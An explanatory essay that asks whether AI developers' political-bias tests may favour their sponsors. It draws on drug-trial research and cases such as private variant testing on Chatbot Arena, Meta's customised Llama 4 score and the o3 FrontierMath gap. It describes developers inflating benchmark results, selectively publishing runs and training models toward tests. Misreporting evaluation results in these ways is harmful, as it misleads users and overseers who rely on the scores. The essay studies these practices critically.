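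Anthropic announced in July 2026 that it had given a total of $40 million in company money to Public First Action, a nonprofit, and that the group could not use the donations to influence any candidate's election. Axios reported that the nonprofit has ties to three super PACs that back candidates. Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* explains that electoral work must not be the primary activity of such a nonprofit, which people usually take to mean less than half of its spending. On that reading, Anthropic's money could still support electoral work indirectly, because spending it on public education would raise the amount of other donors' money that the group may spend on elections.

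Two of Anthropic's founders gave to groups without that restriction. Amodei donated $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Tom Brown gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC, according to *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* (Shultz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, spent far more than any of them. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) cites New York Times reporting that Musk had given at least $276 million since July to help Republicans.

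Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI developers, executives and investors have donated more than $180 million to industry-affiliated groups. The Center, which campaigns for limits on political money, describes all of these donations as an effort to elect friendly candidates, but that description doesn't fit the terms of Anthropic's gifts.

The spending achieved little. Sledge calculated from federal records that the two networks spent $21.3 million for or against one candidate, Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026). Bores lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest general election races lost too, and Democrats won control of Congress (Chow, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, 2026).

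### Why political donors want a neutral chatbot

Someone who learns that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to Trump's super PAC may wonder whether ChatGPT favours Trump. A good bias score gives the company an answer and protects its revenue. *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026), from the public relations trade site Everything-PR, reports that organisers of a boycott called QuitGPT claim 700,000 people have pledged to cancel ChatGPT over his donations. The campaign had nothing to do with what the model writes, and the loss may be small because people can sign a pledge without cancelling.

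Anthropic has its own reasons to seem neutral. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic is launching a 'presidential engagement' effort to advise candidates*, reported that the company plans to advise candidates of both parties on AI policy before the 2028 election. That will be harder if one party regards Claude as an opponent.

But the developers' interests don't always follow party lines. The two networks chose candidates largely for their views on AI regulation, and each backed both Democrats and Republicans. Suppose a chatbot described candidates who favour strict AI laws a little less warmly than those who oppose them. If both groups of candidates were evenly split between the parties, a left–right test could find no bias, even though the slant would serve the developer directly. A test for this conflict of interest would compare answers about supporters and critics of the AI industry.

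### Reasons to measure honestly

Developers have a commercial reason to aim for balance, since people of both parties tend to prefer answers they see as neutral. But each user sees only one side of a paired comparison. A conservative who gets a good conservative essay can't tell whether a liberal would have got a better one. The commercial incentive is therefore to make a model seem fair to each user, which is not quite the same as making it treat users alike.

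Publishing the materials creates a stronger check. Anyone with programming skills, including a journalist, can rerun Anthropic's test, and a rival that did much worse than it expected has a strong reason to do so. Inventing a score would therefore be a foolish risk. OpenAI and Meta released less, so they face less of this pressure.

Staff can also expose misconduct. Brockman told OpenAI employees about the cancelled donation in an internal message that The New York Times obtained. According to Stan's article on the donation, some employees had criticised the original gift, and a group of them planned to pool more than $200,000 for a rival super PAC. A company that faked a bias test would need employees like these to keep quiet about it.

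The law adds a further deterrent. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false statement that matters to a government payment can owe three times the government's loss. Vought's instruction to label bias requirements as material to payment makes such a case easier to bring, although a court would not have to accept the label. False claims to consumers or investors can also be illegal, and those to investors will matter more as OpenAI and Anthropic prepare to list their shares. But these laws target false statements, and a developer can truthfully report that its model scored 95% on its own test, however easy the questions were.

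Engineers have a more practical need for accurate results, because training a model to be fairer is wasted work if the test can't detect the change. They also need to find a slant before a hostile politician does. This gives a developer good reason to have an accurate test, but not necessarily to publish it. A company could use a demanding test internally and show the public only an easier one.

### What different motives would predict

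A developer may want to be unbiased, to look unbiased, or to please the party in power. These motives often lead to the same behaviour, but they lead to different choices when the developer designs a test.

| Choice | To be unbiased | To look unbiased | To please the party in power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition of bias | One that critics on both sides could accept | One that the current model nearly meets | One that matches the party's complaints |
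| Questions | Hard cases, replaced as models improve | Mild or familiar cases | Topics on which the party feels mistreated |
| Scoring | Size and direction of every gap | One high number | More weight on slant against the party |
| Publication | Bad results, and materials for a rerun | Good results, with few details | Proof that an old slant is shrinking |
| After a change of government | Little change | Little change | New topics or a new definition |

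More than one motive could explain each company's test. A company that only wanted to look unbiased would have little reason to admit, as OpenAI did, that its models did worse on charged liberal questions. But a company that wanted to please a Republican White House might have included that result, since it supports the administration's complaint and appeared alongside the news that GPT-5 had improved. Wanting to actually be unbiased would explain the admission just as well.

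Anthropic treats the two sides symmetrically and does not build its score around DEI or any other partisan grievance, which is evidence against a wish to please politicians. Its openness in November 2025 suggests an interest in accuracy, but it set an attainable standard and gave few details about its 99% scores, which better fits a company that wants to look good. All of these motives can exist in one company, because the researchers who build a test, the staff who sell the model and the lobbyists who meet officials want different things from the result.

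The next change of party in the White House, which could come as early as January 2029, will provide better evidence. If a developer then changes its definition of bias or its list of topics in ways that suit the new administration, the best explanation will be a wish to please it. The Democratic Congress that takes office in January 2027 offers an earlier but weaker test, because Congress can hold hearings and pass laws but does not choose which models agencies buy.

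## Does the sponsor of a study change what the study finds?

An incentive to get a good result doesn't prove that the result is distorted. But over decades of study, medical researchers have found that studies funded by a product's maker favour the product more often than other studies do, a pattern known as the sponsor effect. This is partly because companies test products they expect to do well. But trials comparing the same two drugs also tend to have different results depending on who sponsors them, mostly because of choices about what to test and publish rather than faked data.

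### How often industry studies favour the sponsor

The broadest summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. It combined 75 papers, each comparing industry-funded studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

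Industry-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independently funded ones to report that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to draw conclusions in its favour (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 independently funded studies reported that a product worked, a ratio of 1.27 would mean that about 64 of every 100 industry-funded studies did. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. Only four papers compared findings on side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

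Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, called this "definitive evidence" of bias, according to Medical Xpress' *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (2017). The ratios alone don't justify such a strong claim, because the two groups of studies often tested different products. A company that paid only for trials of its most promising drugs would get more favorable results even if it ran every trial perfectly.

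This objection has less force against a 1998 study of passive smoking by Deborah Barnes and Bero. They collected 106 review articles on whether other people's smoke harms health. The reviewers were interpreting published research that was open to all of them, not testing products of their own. Of the 31 reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Differences in the quality of the reviews did not explain the gap.

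Tobacco companies may have hired scientists who already doubted that tobacco was harmful, rather than changing anyone's mind. A European Environment Agency chapter on the industry's research lists funding and publishing supportive work among the industry's strategies, along with suppressing unfavourable research and trying to change scientific standards. Readers are misled whether the sponsor picks a sympathetic author or sways a neutral one. But the size of this gap is a poor guide to other industries, because the tobacco industry's main aim was to create controversy about a deadly product.

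### When rival companies test the same drugs

In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (2006), Heres, Davis and colleagues found that trials funded by rival drug companies often disagree about which company's drug is better. The three drugs in the title are newer treatments for schizophrenia, each from a different company. If companies simply funded trials of better products, the rivals' trials should agree.

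The researchers took the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared two such drugs and replaced the drugs' names and doses with neutral labels. Two doctors who didn't know the sponsors then judged which drug each abstract favoured, and in 27 of the 30 it was the sponsor's. Trials of the same two drugs also reached opposite conclusions depending on which maker had paid for them.

Two drugs can't each be better than the other in general, so this pattern can't be explained by companies choosing to fund trials of the better drug. Each company could still be right about the particular doses and patients in its own trial. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reports a similar pattern for statins, which lower cholesterol. Every company-funded study in that review found the sponsor's own statin to be good value, even compared with competing statins.

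The contradictory trials were still useful. *A Meta-Analysis of Head-to-Head Comparisons of Second-Generation Antipsychotics* later combined 78 studies with 13,558 participants and found that olanzapine worked better than risperidone, which worked better than quetiapine. A doctor who had seen only one company's trials could easily have ranked the drugs differently.

### The same pair of drugs, with and without the sponsor

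In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (2024), the Ohio State University economist Oostrom measured how much better antidepressants and antipsychotics look when their maker is involved. Heres and colleagues had compared sponsors with each other but had not measured this effect. Different funders often test exactly the same drugs against each other, so Oostrom could compare their results. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better in only one.

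The main analysis covers 509 published trials. Oostrom counts a drug as sponsored if its maker or marketer funded the trial, employed an author, or appeared in the authors' conflict-of-interest statement. Trials comparing the antidepressant paroxetine with a placebo illustrate the method's two steps.

| Trials of paroxetine | Patients who improved on paroxetine | Patients who improved on placebo | Advantage of paroxetine |
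|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsored by its maker | 47% | 31% | 16 points |
| Not sponsored by its maker | 25% | 23% | 2 points |

The first step is to subtract the placebo result from the drug result within each group of trials, which gives the drug's advantage over the placebo. This matters because patients in the sponsored trials improved more even on the placebo, which suggests that the patients or conditions differed. Subtracting one group's advantage from the other's then gives a sponsor effect of 14 percentage points. The effect was positive in 31 of the 42 drug combinations that Oostrom could compare in this way.

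To combine all the trials, Oostrom estimated the equation

y = α + β × Sponsor + γX + G + ε.

Here y is how well a drug did in a trial relative to the placebo or the least effective drug, and Sponsor is 1 if the drug's maker was involved and 0 if not. X stands for the year of publication and the rating scale. G gives each drug a separate baseline against each rival, so trials of Effexor against Prozac are compared only with other trials of Effexor against Prozac. α is a constant, and ε is the error term. The number of interest is β, the extra benefit a drug appears to have when its maker is involved.

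Oostrom estimates β at 0.17 standard deviations, with a 95% margin of error of about 0.10. The average advantage of a drug in these trials was 0.35, so the sponsorship effect was about half as large. A sponsored drug was also 28 percentage points more likely to be the most effective treatment in its trial; the average for all treatments was 39%.

The estimate falls to 0.10 when larger trials count for more. For antipsychotics alone it is 0.09 and could be due to chance, although Heres and colleagues found contradictory results for these drugs. Antipsychotics made up only about a quarter of the data, so Oostrom was less likely to detect an effect for them.

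Competition between sponsors made the effect larger. It was 39% of the average advantage when Oostrom compared industry-funded trials with trials that had no industry sponsor, but 83% when every trial had an industry sponsor. In the second case, one company has a reason to make a drug look good and its rival has a reason to make it look bad. An AI developer that publishes scores for competitors' models alongside its own, as Anthropic did in November 2025, has a reason to make its own models look good and its competitors' models look bad.

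### Do companies just fund the winners?

The objection is partly right. Oostrom found that companies do fund trials of more effective drugs than governments and universities do. They also choose weaker competing drugs to test theirs against, ones that had done worse in other trials by 0.13 standard deviations. A simple comparison of industry-funded and independent trials therefore overstates the effect of sponsorship. Oostrom avoids both problems by comparing each drug's results only across trials that tested it against the same competing drug.

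Timing could still explain part of the sponsor effect. A drug may reach the market partly because its early trials gave good results by chance, and later trials will then tend to give less impressive ones. Companies sponsor more of the early trials, so chance could look like a sponsor effect. When Oostrom adjusted for how long before or after approval each trial appeared, the effect fell from 0.17 to about 0.14. Using only trials published after approval gave nearly the same figure, so chance of this kind explains perhaps a fifth of the effect.

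A company might also pick patients or conditions that suit its drug. Oostrom looked at dose, length of treatment, number of patients, age, sex, severity of illness and dropout rates. Together these predicted only 4% of the sponsor effect, but the estimate is so imprecise that the true share could be as high as 45%. The data also omitted some things that could matter, such as how closely doctors monitored patients.

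This last possibility is different from funding winners, because a company that picks the conditions in which its drug does best affects the result without showing that the drug is better. The objection explains some of the gap in the Cochrane review, but it doesn't explain most of Oostrom's estimate.

### Trials that never reached a journal

Most of the effect Oostrom found seems to come from what happens after a trial ends. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) provides the clearest evidence that unfavourable trials go unpublished. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register the trials it will rely on with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), state in advance how it will analyse them, and then report the results. Turner and colleagues used these files to find 74 trials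 of 12 antidepressants, then looked for each trial in the medical journals.

| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The published articles reported positive results for 48 of 51 trials (94%), while the FDA's files showed positive results for 51% of trials. The drugs' average benefit over a placebo was 0.41 standard deviations in the journals but 0.31 in the files, so publication inflated it by about a third.

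Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. They also had no independently funded trials for comparison. Oostrom's data help with both problems. When a company's own drug did one standard deviation better, the trial was about 15 percentage points more likely to be published. For drugs without a sponsor in the trial, the increase was only 3 points and could be due to chance. This difference suggests that sponsors were responsible for much of the selection, because a preference for good results among journals should have affected both groups similarly.

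Nobody knows how many trials are missing, so Oostrom calculated how far the sponsor effect would shrink under different assumptions. The data included 77 unpublished trials. To estimate how many others there were, Oostrom searched a public registry for comparable antidepressant trials submitted from 2006 to 2010. The data had results for only 23% of them, which suggests that for every trial with known results there are about four trials in total, including that one.

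| Assumption about missing trials | Reduction in the sponsor effect |
|---|---|
| None are missing beyond the 77 | About 20% |
| There were four trials for every known unpublished one | About 50% |
| There were four trials for every trial in the data, published or not | About 90% |

The last figure depends on the missing trials having results like those of the 77 known ones. That may be wrong, since some companies or researchers may have registered trials they never finished. Selective publication is probably the largest cause of the sponsor effect in these data, but it could account for anywhere from a fifth of the effect to nearly all of it.

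### What happened after preregistration

Preregistering a study means publishing its design before anyone knows the results. Since 2005, a group of leading medical journals has refused to publish trials that researchers did not register before enrolling patients. Registration makes it easier to notice when a trial's results were never published or its plan changed.

The sponsor effect was 0.22 standard deviations in trials published up to 2005 and about 0.07 in later ones. Oostrom also found an effect of about zero in registered trials and 0.19 in unregistered ones, but this comparison is less certain because only 12% of the sample was registered.

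Preregistration may not explain all of the improvement. A 2007 US law required companies to report their results, and attitudes to openness were changing at the same time. Registration also doesn't guarantee publication, since only a small share of registered trials have results.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the earlier comparison for four antidepressants approved from 2008 to 2013 and found a similar improvement. Journals accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. They overstated the newer drugs' benefit by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10 for the older drugs. But the newer drugs also had a smaller true benefit, so the overstatement fell less as a share of that benefit, from about a third to about a fifth. Five negative trials of one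 drug, vilazodone, never appeared in a journal.

### Five ways to shape a result without faking data

A sponsor can influence a study through the question, the comparator, the outcome measure, the decision to publish and the wording of the conclusions, and each of these choices can look reasonable on its own.

A company can get a favourable result by asking a question whose answer it already knows. Heres and colleagues give the example of a trial that compares weight gain on the sponsor's drug, which is known to cause little, with weight gain on a drug known to cause a lot. The result will be accurate, but doctors will learn almost nothing new from it, and nothing about which drug is better at treating schizophrenia.

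A company can test its product against a weak rival, or against a strong rival used badly. Risperidone works best at roughly 4 to 8 milligrams a day. Higher doses cause more side effects without more benefit, but some trials allowed up to 12 milligrams. Other trials limited olanzapine to 15 milligrams a day, although 20 was its most effective dose. Heres and colleagues could not prove that these choices changed the results, because that would take a new trial with better doses. They suggested that a company planning a trial ask the competitor what dose of its drug to use.

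Many trials measure several outcomes, and a sponsor can emphasise the one that turned out well. In the 11 trials that journal articles presented as positive, contrary to the FDA's judgement, the drug had failed on the main outcome the company had specified in advance. The articles highlighted a different, favourable outcome, and nine of them left out the original one. A sponsor can also set an easy standard for success. Some of the schizophrenia trials were designed to show that a drug was about as good as its rival, but a drug with little more than 60% of the rival's benefit would have met their standard.

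Oostrom notes that psychiatric trials rely on subjective ratings, which leave more room for influence than laboratory tests do. Political bias tests have the same weakness because they have no answer key.

Selective publication is easier for an AI developer than for a drug company. A late-stage drug trial costs an average of $35 million, and regulators see the results even if no journal publishes them. A developer can run a set of prompts many times at little cost, change the wording or the grader between runs, and publish the version it likes best. Outsiders have no equivalent of the FDA's files where they could look for the unpublished versions. This makes selective publication hard to detect, but it is not evidence that any developer has done it.

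Finally, a sponsor can describe an unremarkable result in favourable terms. The Cochrane reviewers found that conclusions matched results 0.83 times as often in industry-funded studies as in other studies. *Changing conclusions on secondhand smoke in a sudden infant death syndrome review* describes a review, funded by the tobacco industry, whose conclusions about the danger to infants changed. Academic authors' final say over what they publish, which defenders of such funding cite as a safeguard, did not prevent the change. Parents and doctors who relied on the conclusions were the most likely to be misled.

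Preregistration works best against selective publication and switched outcomes. It does little to prevent an uninformative question or an unfair comparator, because a company can register a one-sided trial and run it as planned.

### Industry trials are often well run

The sponsor effect does not mean companies do sloppy research. The Cochrane reviewers found no difference between industry-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients to treatments or tracked them. Industry studies were better at blinding, which means keeping patients and researchers from knowing who receives which treatment.

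Heres and colleagues also praised company trials for their careful data management and regular audits. Independent trials are often too small to detect real differences, and those in their sample had between 9 and 113 patients per group. Independent studies avoid one source of error, but they can still give the wrong answer if they are small or careless.

A trial can pass every standard quality check and still favour its sponsor, because the checks cover how well researchers carried out the trial, not whether the question was worth asking or the comparator was fair. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* gives a small example from reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Most of the reviews had serious weaknesses, whoever had paid for them. But three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had results that favoured sweeteners,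 compared with one of the 23 reviews without industry funding. With only four industry reviews, the size of that gap is very uncertain.

For the same reason, clear documentation and a large set of prompts are not enough to show that a developer's political bias test is fair.

### Recent evidence and an exception

Recent studies still find a link between funding and results, though most cannot isolate the sponsor's effect as Oostrom did. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* examined 409 highly cited trials with industry funding. Results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the trials funded only by industry and in 80% of those that also had other funders. Trials with a publicly available protocol, the detailed plan of the study, were no less likely to favour the sponsor. Successful trials attract more citations, so both percentages are probably higher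 than among all trials.

*Standalone interspinous process devices for lumbar spinal stenosis*, a 2026 review of spinal implants, cites earlier research in which about 85% of industry-funded orthopaedic trials had favourable results, a significantly higher share than among other trials. The citation shows that surgeons are still concerned about the problem, but the review adds no new measurement, and companies may again have chosen to test the most promising treatments.

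Industry-funded studies sometimes report smaller benefits than other studies. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* combined animal experiments on whether statins protect against clogged arteries and found larger benefits in those without industry funding. Even so, 18 of 19 industry-funded studies drew conclusions in favour of the drug, compared with 21 of 28 others, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

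One plausible explanation is that a company uses animal experiments to decide whether a drug is worth testing in people, so an inflated result could lead it to waste millions on a drug that fails. But when a drug is already on sale, the company can show trial results to doctors and use them in advertising. Oostrom found a larger sponsor effect for drugs that went on to sell more, although good published results may themselves have increased the sales. The medical evidence gives more reason to worry about the scores AI developers publish than about the ones they use internally.

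## Has the same pattern been seen in tests of AI models?

The same pattern has been seen to some extent in tests of AI models. In 2025, outsiders found that two prominent scores, one from Meta and one from OpenAI, did not apply to the model the public could use. Researchers also found that some developers could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one result. These cases concern general ability and mathematics, not political bias, and the developers had innocent explanations for at least part of what happened.

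### Private tests on a public leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where people type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Its operator, LMArena, turns the votes into scores by assuming that model i beats model j with probability

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ),

where π is a model's strength. A lead of 50 points means winning about 57% of votes, leaving ties aside.

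In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed two million of these contests. They found that some developers entered several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels and could then publish only the version they preferred. The researchers counted 27 such versions from Meta in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including a separate leaderboard for images. They also counted 10 from Google between January and March 2025, and found none from academic labs.

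Picking the best of several scores raises the expected result even if all the versions are equally good, because some will score higher by chance. The gain depends on how many versions a developer tests and how widely their scores spread. The table gives the expected gain in points if the scores follow a bell curve, with the spread measured as a standard deviation.

| Versions tested | Spread of 5 points | Spread of 10 points | Spread of 30 points |
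|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 10 | 8 | 15 | 46 |
| 20 | 9 | 19 | 56 |
| 50 | 11 | 22 | 67 |

Singh and colleagues simulated this gain, but their paper gives inconsistent figures. It reports about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that Singh and colleagues had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It put the real gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

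The table suggests why the two sides disagreed so much. A gain of 11 points from 50 versions implies a spread of about 5 points, roughly what chance would produce after 3,000 votes. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions implies a spread of nearly 30, so the versions would have to differ in how much voters like them. LMArena considers finding the better version a benefit of testing. Singh and colleagues reply, in effect, that a developer with many attempts can overtake a rival that has better models on average but enters only one.

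The researchers also tested this on LMArena itself. Two identical copies of a small model scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly pointed out that the margins of error overlap, so the difference could easily be chance. But a developer that can discard the lower score benefits from chance. A better defense of LMArena is that new votes keep arriving after a release and gradually correct a lucky score. A political bias score that a developer publishes once is not corrected this way.

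Training on Arena data may matter more than luck. Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a model on equal amounts of data, of which 0%, 30% or 70% came from Arena contests. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena users. As the share of Arena data increased, the copies' win rate against one of Meta's models rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then 49.9%. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, were 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so the improvement did not carry over.

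LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses fixed prompts and an AI grader, unlike the leaderboard. That difference makes the experiment weaker evidence about the leaderboard but more relevant to tests of political bias, because OpenAI and Anthropic also use fixed prompts and AI graders in theirs.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, a developer that competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after noticing that their own model appeared in few contests. LMArena, which was defending its reputation, accused them of putting the share of open models at 8.8% when the true figure was 40.9%. But the paper gives 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for models with downloadable weights, which together come close to LMArena's figure.

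The leaderboard has since changed some of its rules. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 the site has marked the score of any model first tested anonymously as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. Under the April 2026 rules, Arena lists every model it retires and doesn't let developers halt the test of a model that is already public. But developers may still test several unreleased versions and get the results privately. Singh and colleagues had called for the site to publish every score and to set a fixed limit on how many versions a developer can test at a time, such as three.

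### The Llama 4 that Meta tested

When Meta launched Llama 4 in April 2025, its announcement credited "an experimental chat version" of the Maverick model with a score of 1,417 on the LMArena leaderboard, according to the programmer Simon Willison. That score put it in second place. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that the version people could download was different, and that it ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it a few days later.

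The experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. With LMArena's optional adjustment for length and formatting, the model fell from second to fifth. The drop to 32nd may have been less serious than it sounds, since many models on the leaderboard had nearly the same score.

Meta had some defence. No rule specifically banned customised models, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena replied that Meta should have made the customisation clearer. Meta's head of generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, denied that the company had trained on test questions and blamed uneven quality on early technical problems at the services hosting the model. Those problems could explain some poor results elsewhere, but not why Meta advertised the score of a model it hadn't released.

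Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later admitted that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder. LeCun was leaving to found a company and openly criticized Meta, but his account fits what outsiders had already found.

Outside tests also made Llama 4 look worse than it was. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had been rejecting answers phrased as "The best answer is A". Once it accepted them, the smaller Llama 4 model's score on the firm's index rose from 36 to 43.

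### OpenAI and FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its o3 model could solve more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems from the research institute Epoch AI. Other models solved about 2%. OpenAI had paid for the benchmark, but few people knew that when it announced the result.

Epoch AI described the terms of its agreement with OpenAI in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose OpenAI's involvement publicly, and received it only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems didn't know who the sponsor was. Fortune (2025) called the affair "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". OpenAI has denied using the problems to guide o3's development.

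Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 on the FrontierMath benchmark in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%, lower than OpenAI's own figure, BusinessGhana reported. There was a similar gap for a smaller model, o3-mini. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares OpenAI's figure of 32% for that model with Epoch AI's 11%.

Neither gap proves that OpenAI cheated. GizmoTechGuru's *Behind the Numbers* (2025) quotes Epoch AI as saying that OpenAI may have got its o3 result by giving the model better supporting software or more computing time, or by using a different selection of problems (180 instead of 290). ARC Prize, which had tested o3 before its release, added that the public o3 was a different model and that every released version used less computing power than the one it had tested. OpenAI had also said at launch that its score came from "aggressive" computing settings. Together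 these differences could explain the whole gap, but a customer who relied on the 25% figure would still have expected too much.

Epoch AI also published the lower score, an unwelcome result, even though OpenAI funded it and had commissioned more work from it. The funding did delay disclosure.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the benchmark's page, now discloses the funding and OpenAI's exclusive access to some problems. In June 2026, Epoch AI also corrected or removed 147 of the 350 problems (42%). The benchmark needed these repairs even though math problems have right answers, and its scores depended heavily on how the tester ran the model. Scores on a political bias test also depend heavily on how the tester runs the model, and such a test has no answer key to correct.

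### What developers disclose and what outsiders test

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. It graded the detail reported on each of seven subjects, including bias, privacy and environmental impact, from 0 (nothing reported) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation and put it in context). Developers averaged 0.77 and outside evaluators 2.64.

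The method exaggerates this gap. The researchers found outside studies by searching for evaluations on each subject, so a study that reported nothing on a subject would rarely appear, but a developer's report got a zero for every subject it left out. The study also measured how much detail was reported, not whether the evaluations were sound or the results flattering. Some of its authors disclosed that they had worked on the models or evaluations it covers.

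The study uses "bias" mainly to mean stereotypes and harmful portrayals of social groups. Developers' average score on bias fell from 1.5 in early 2023 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third. The quarterly figures fluctuate because some cover only a few models. But one employee of a commercial developer told the researchers that bias was not a priority: "Given the current political climate [...] it's something we downplay." The employee also said that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or are required by regulation.

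This is one of only ten interviews, and it is not about left–right bias, but it is direct testimony that politics can influence which kinds of bias a developer emphasises.

Outside studies can also have undisclosed conflicts of interest, as social media research shows. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 articles in leading journals. In 49% of them, at least one author had recent ties to Meta, Google, Microsoft or X that the journals' rules would require them to disclose. Readers could find such a tie in only 20% of the articles. Of the 227 articles that declared no competing interests, 42% had such a tie.

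The ties included past collaboration as well as funding and employment, so 49% is not the share of research that companies paid for. Bak-Coleman and colleagues did not test whether the findings favoured the companies, but they found that ties were more common than expected in research on how people share misinformation and less common in research on how platforms work. Companies may have steered researchers towards studying users' behaviour, or researchers already interested in that subject may have needed the companies' data. In either case, every article could be accurate while the literature as a whole included too little research on the platforms.

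### How far the drug evidence carries over

The best reason to expect a smaller sponsor effect in AI is that outsiders can easily repeat a test, whereas repeating a drug trial takes patients, doctors and years. LMArena took days to test the public version of Llama 4, and Epoch AI tested o3 within days of its launch.

Outsiders often can't rerun a full test because developers release only part of it. They may also have to wait for access to the model. OpenAI announced its o3 score four months before the public could use o3.

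Company-funded drug trials usually favoured the company's own drug. Anthropic published a test in which two rivals' models scored higher than its own, which is further evidence that AI tests do not simply follow the same pattern. But this is only one test, and a developer can benefit if its model ranks near the top without being first.

The sponsor effect in the drug trials Oostrom studied shrank after journals began to require registration. AI developers have no equivalent place to record a test before running it, so a sponsor effect may be more likely to persist in their tests. Private testing on Chatbot Arena closely resembles the selective publication of drug trials.

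A developer who repeated an identical test and reported the best score would gain little. With 1,350 independent pairs and a true score of 95%, the standard deviation due to chance would be about 0.6 points, and the best of ten runs would be only about 0.9 points too high. The developer could gain more by changing the questions, grader or settings between runs.

The pattern is harder to detect in tests of political bias because they have no answer key. Epoch AI and OpenAI got different results, but both were counting correct solutions to mathematics problems. If an outsider gives a model a worse political bias score than its developer did, the developer can reply that the outsider defined bias badly, and may be right.

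Unlike a drug company, which can't reshape a pill to suit the questions in a trial, an AI developer can also train its model on material like its own test. Singh and colleagues more than doubled a model's success rate this way without improving its general knowledge. The resulting score would be accurate and easy to reproduce, so outsiders would need new questions, rather than a rerun of the same test, to expose the problem.

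The reasons for a sponsor effect probably apply to political bias tests too, but the size of the effect in medicine does not. Rerunning the tests should make false or careless claims rarer, but it does much less to stop developers from choosing a favourable definition of bias, leaving attempts unpublished or training their models towards the test.

### How to measure a sponsor effect in political bias tests

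None of the studies above compares political bias results according to who paid for the test. A study that did so could adapt Oostrom's method and compare the same two models in tests by different sponsors:

Lᵢⱼₜ = αᵢⱼ + βSᵢⱼₜ + εᵢⱼₜ.

L is model i's lead over model j in test t, measured on a scale common to all the tests. S is 1 if i's developer ran or funded the test, −1 if j's developer did, and 0 if neither did. α is the usual gap between the two models, β is the advantage a model gets when its developer ran or funded the test, and ε is the error term.

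Anthropic's November 2025 test put Claude Sonnet 4.5 five points ahead of GPT-5. Suppose OpenAI compared the same models and found GPT-5 three points ahead, while outsiders found Claude one point ahead. Then α would be 1 and β would be 4. The OpenAI and outside results are invented, and OpenAI's published test covers only its own models. The main obstacle to such a study is that few tests include competitors' models. Oostrom had 509 trials, and a handful of bias tests would give a very imprecise estimate.

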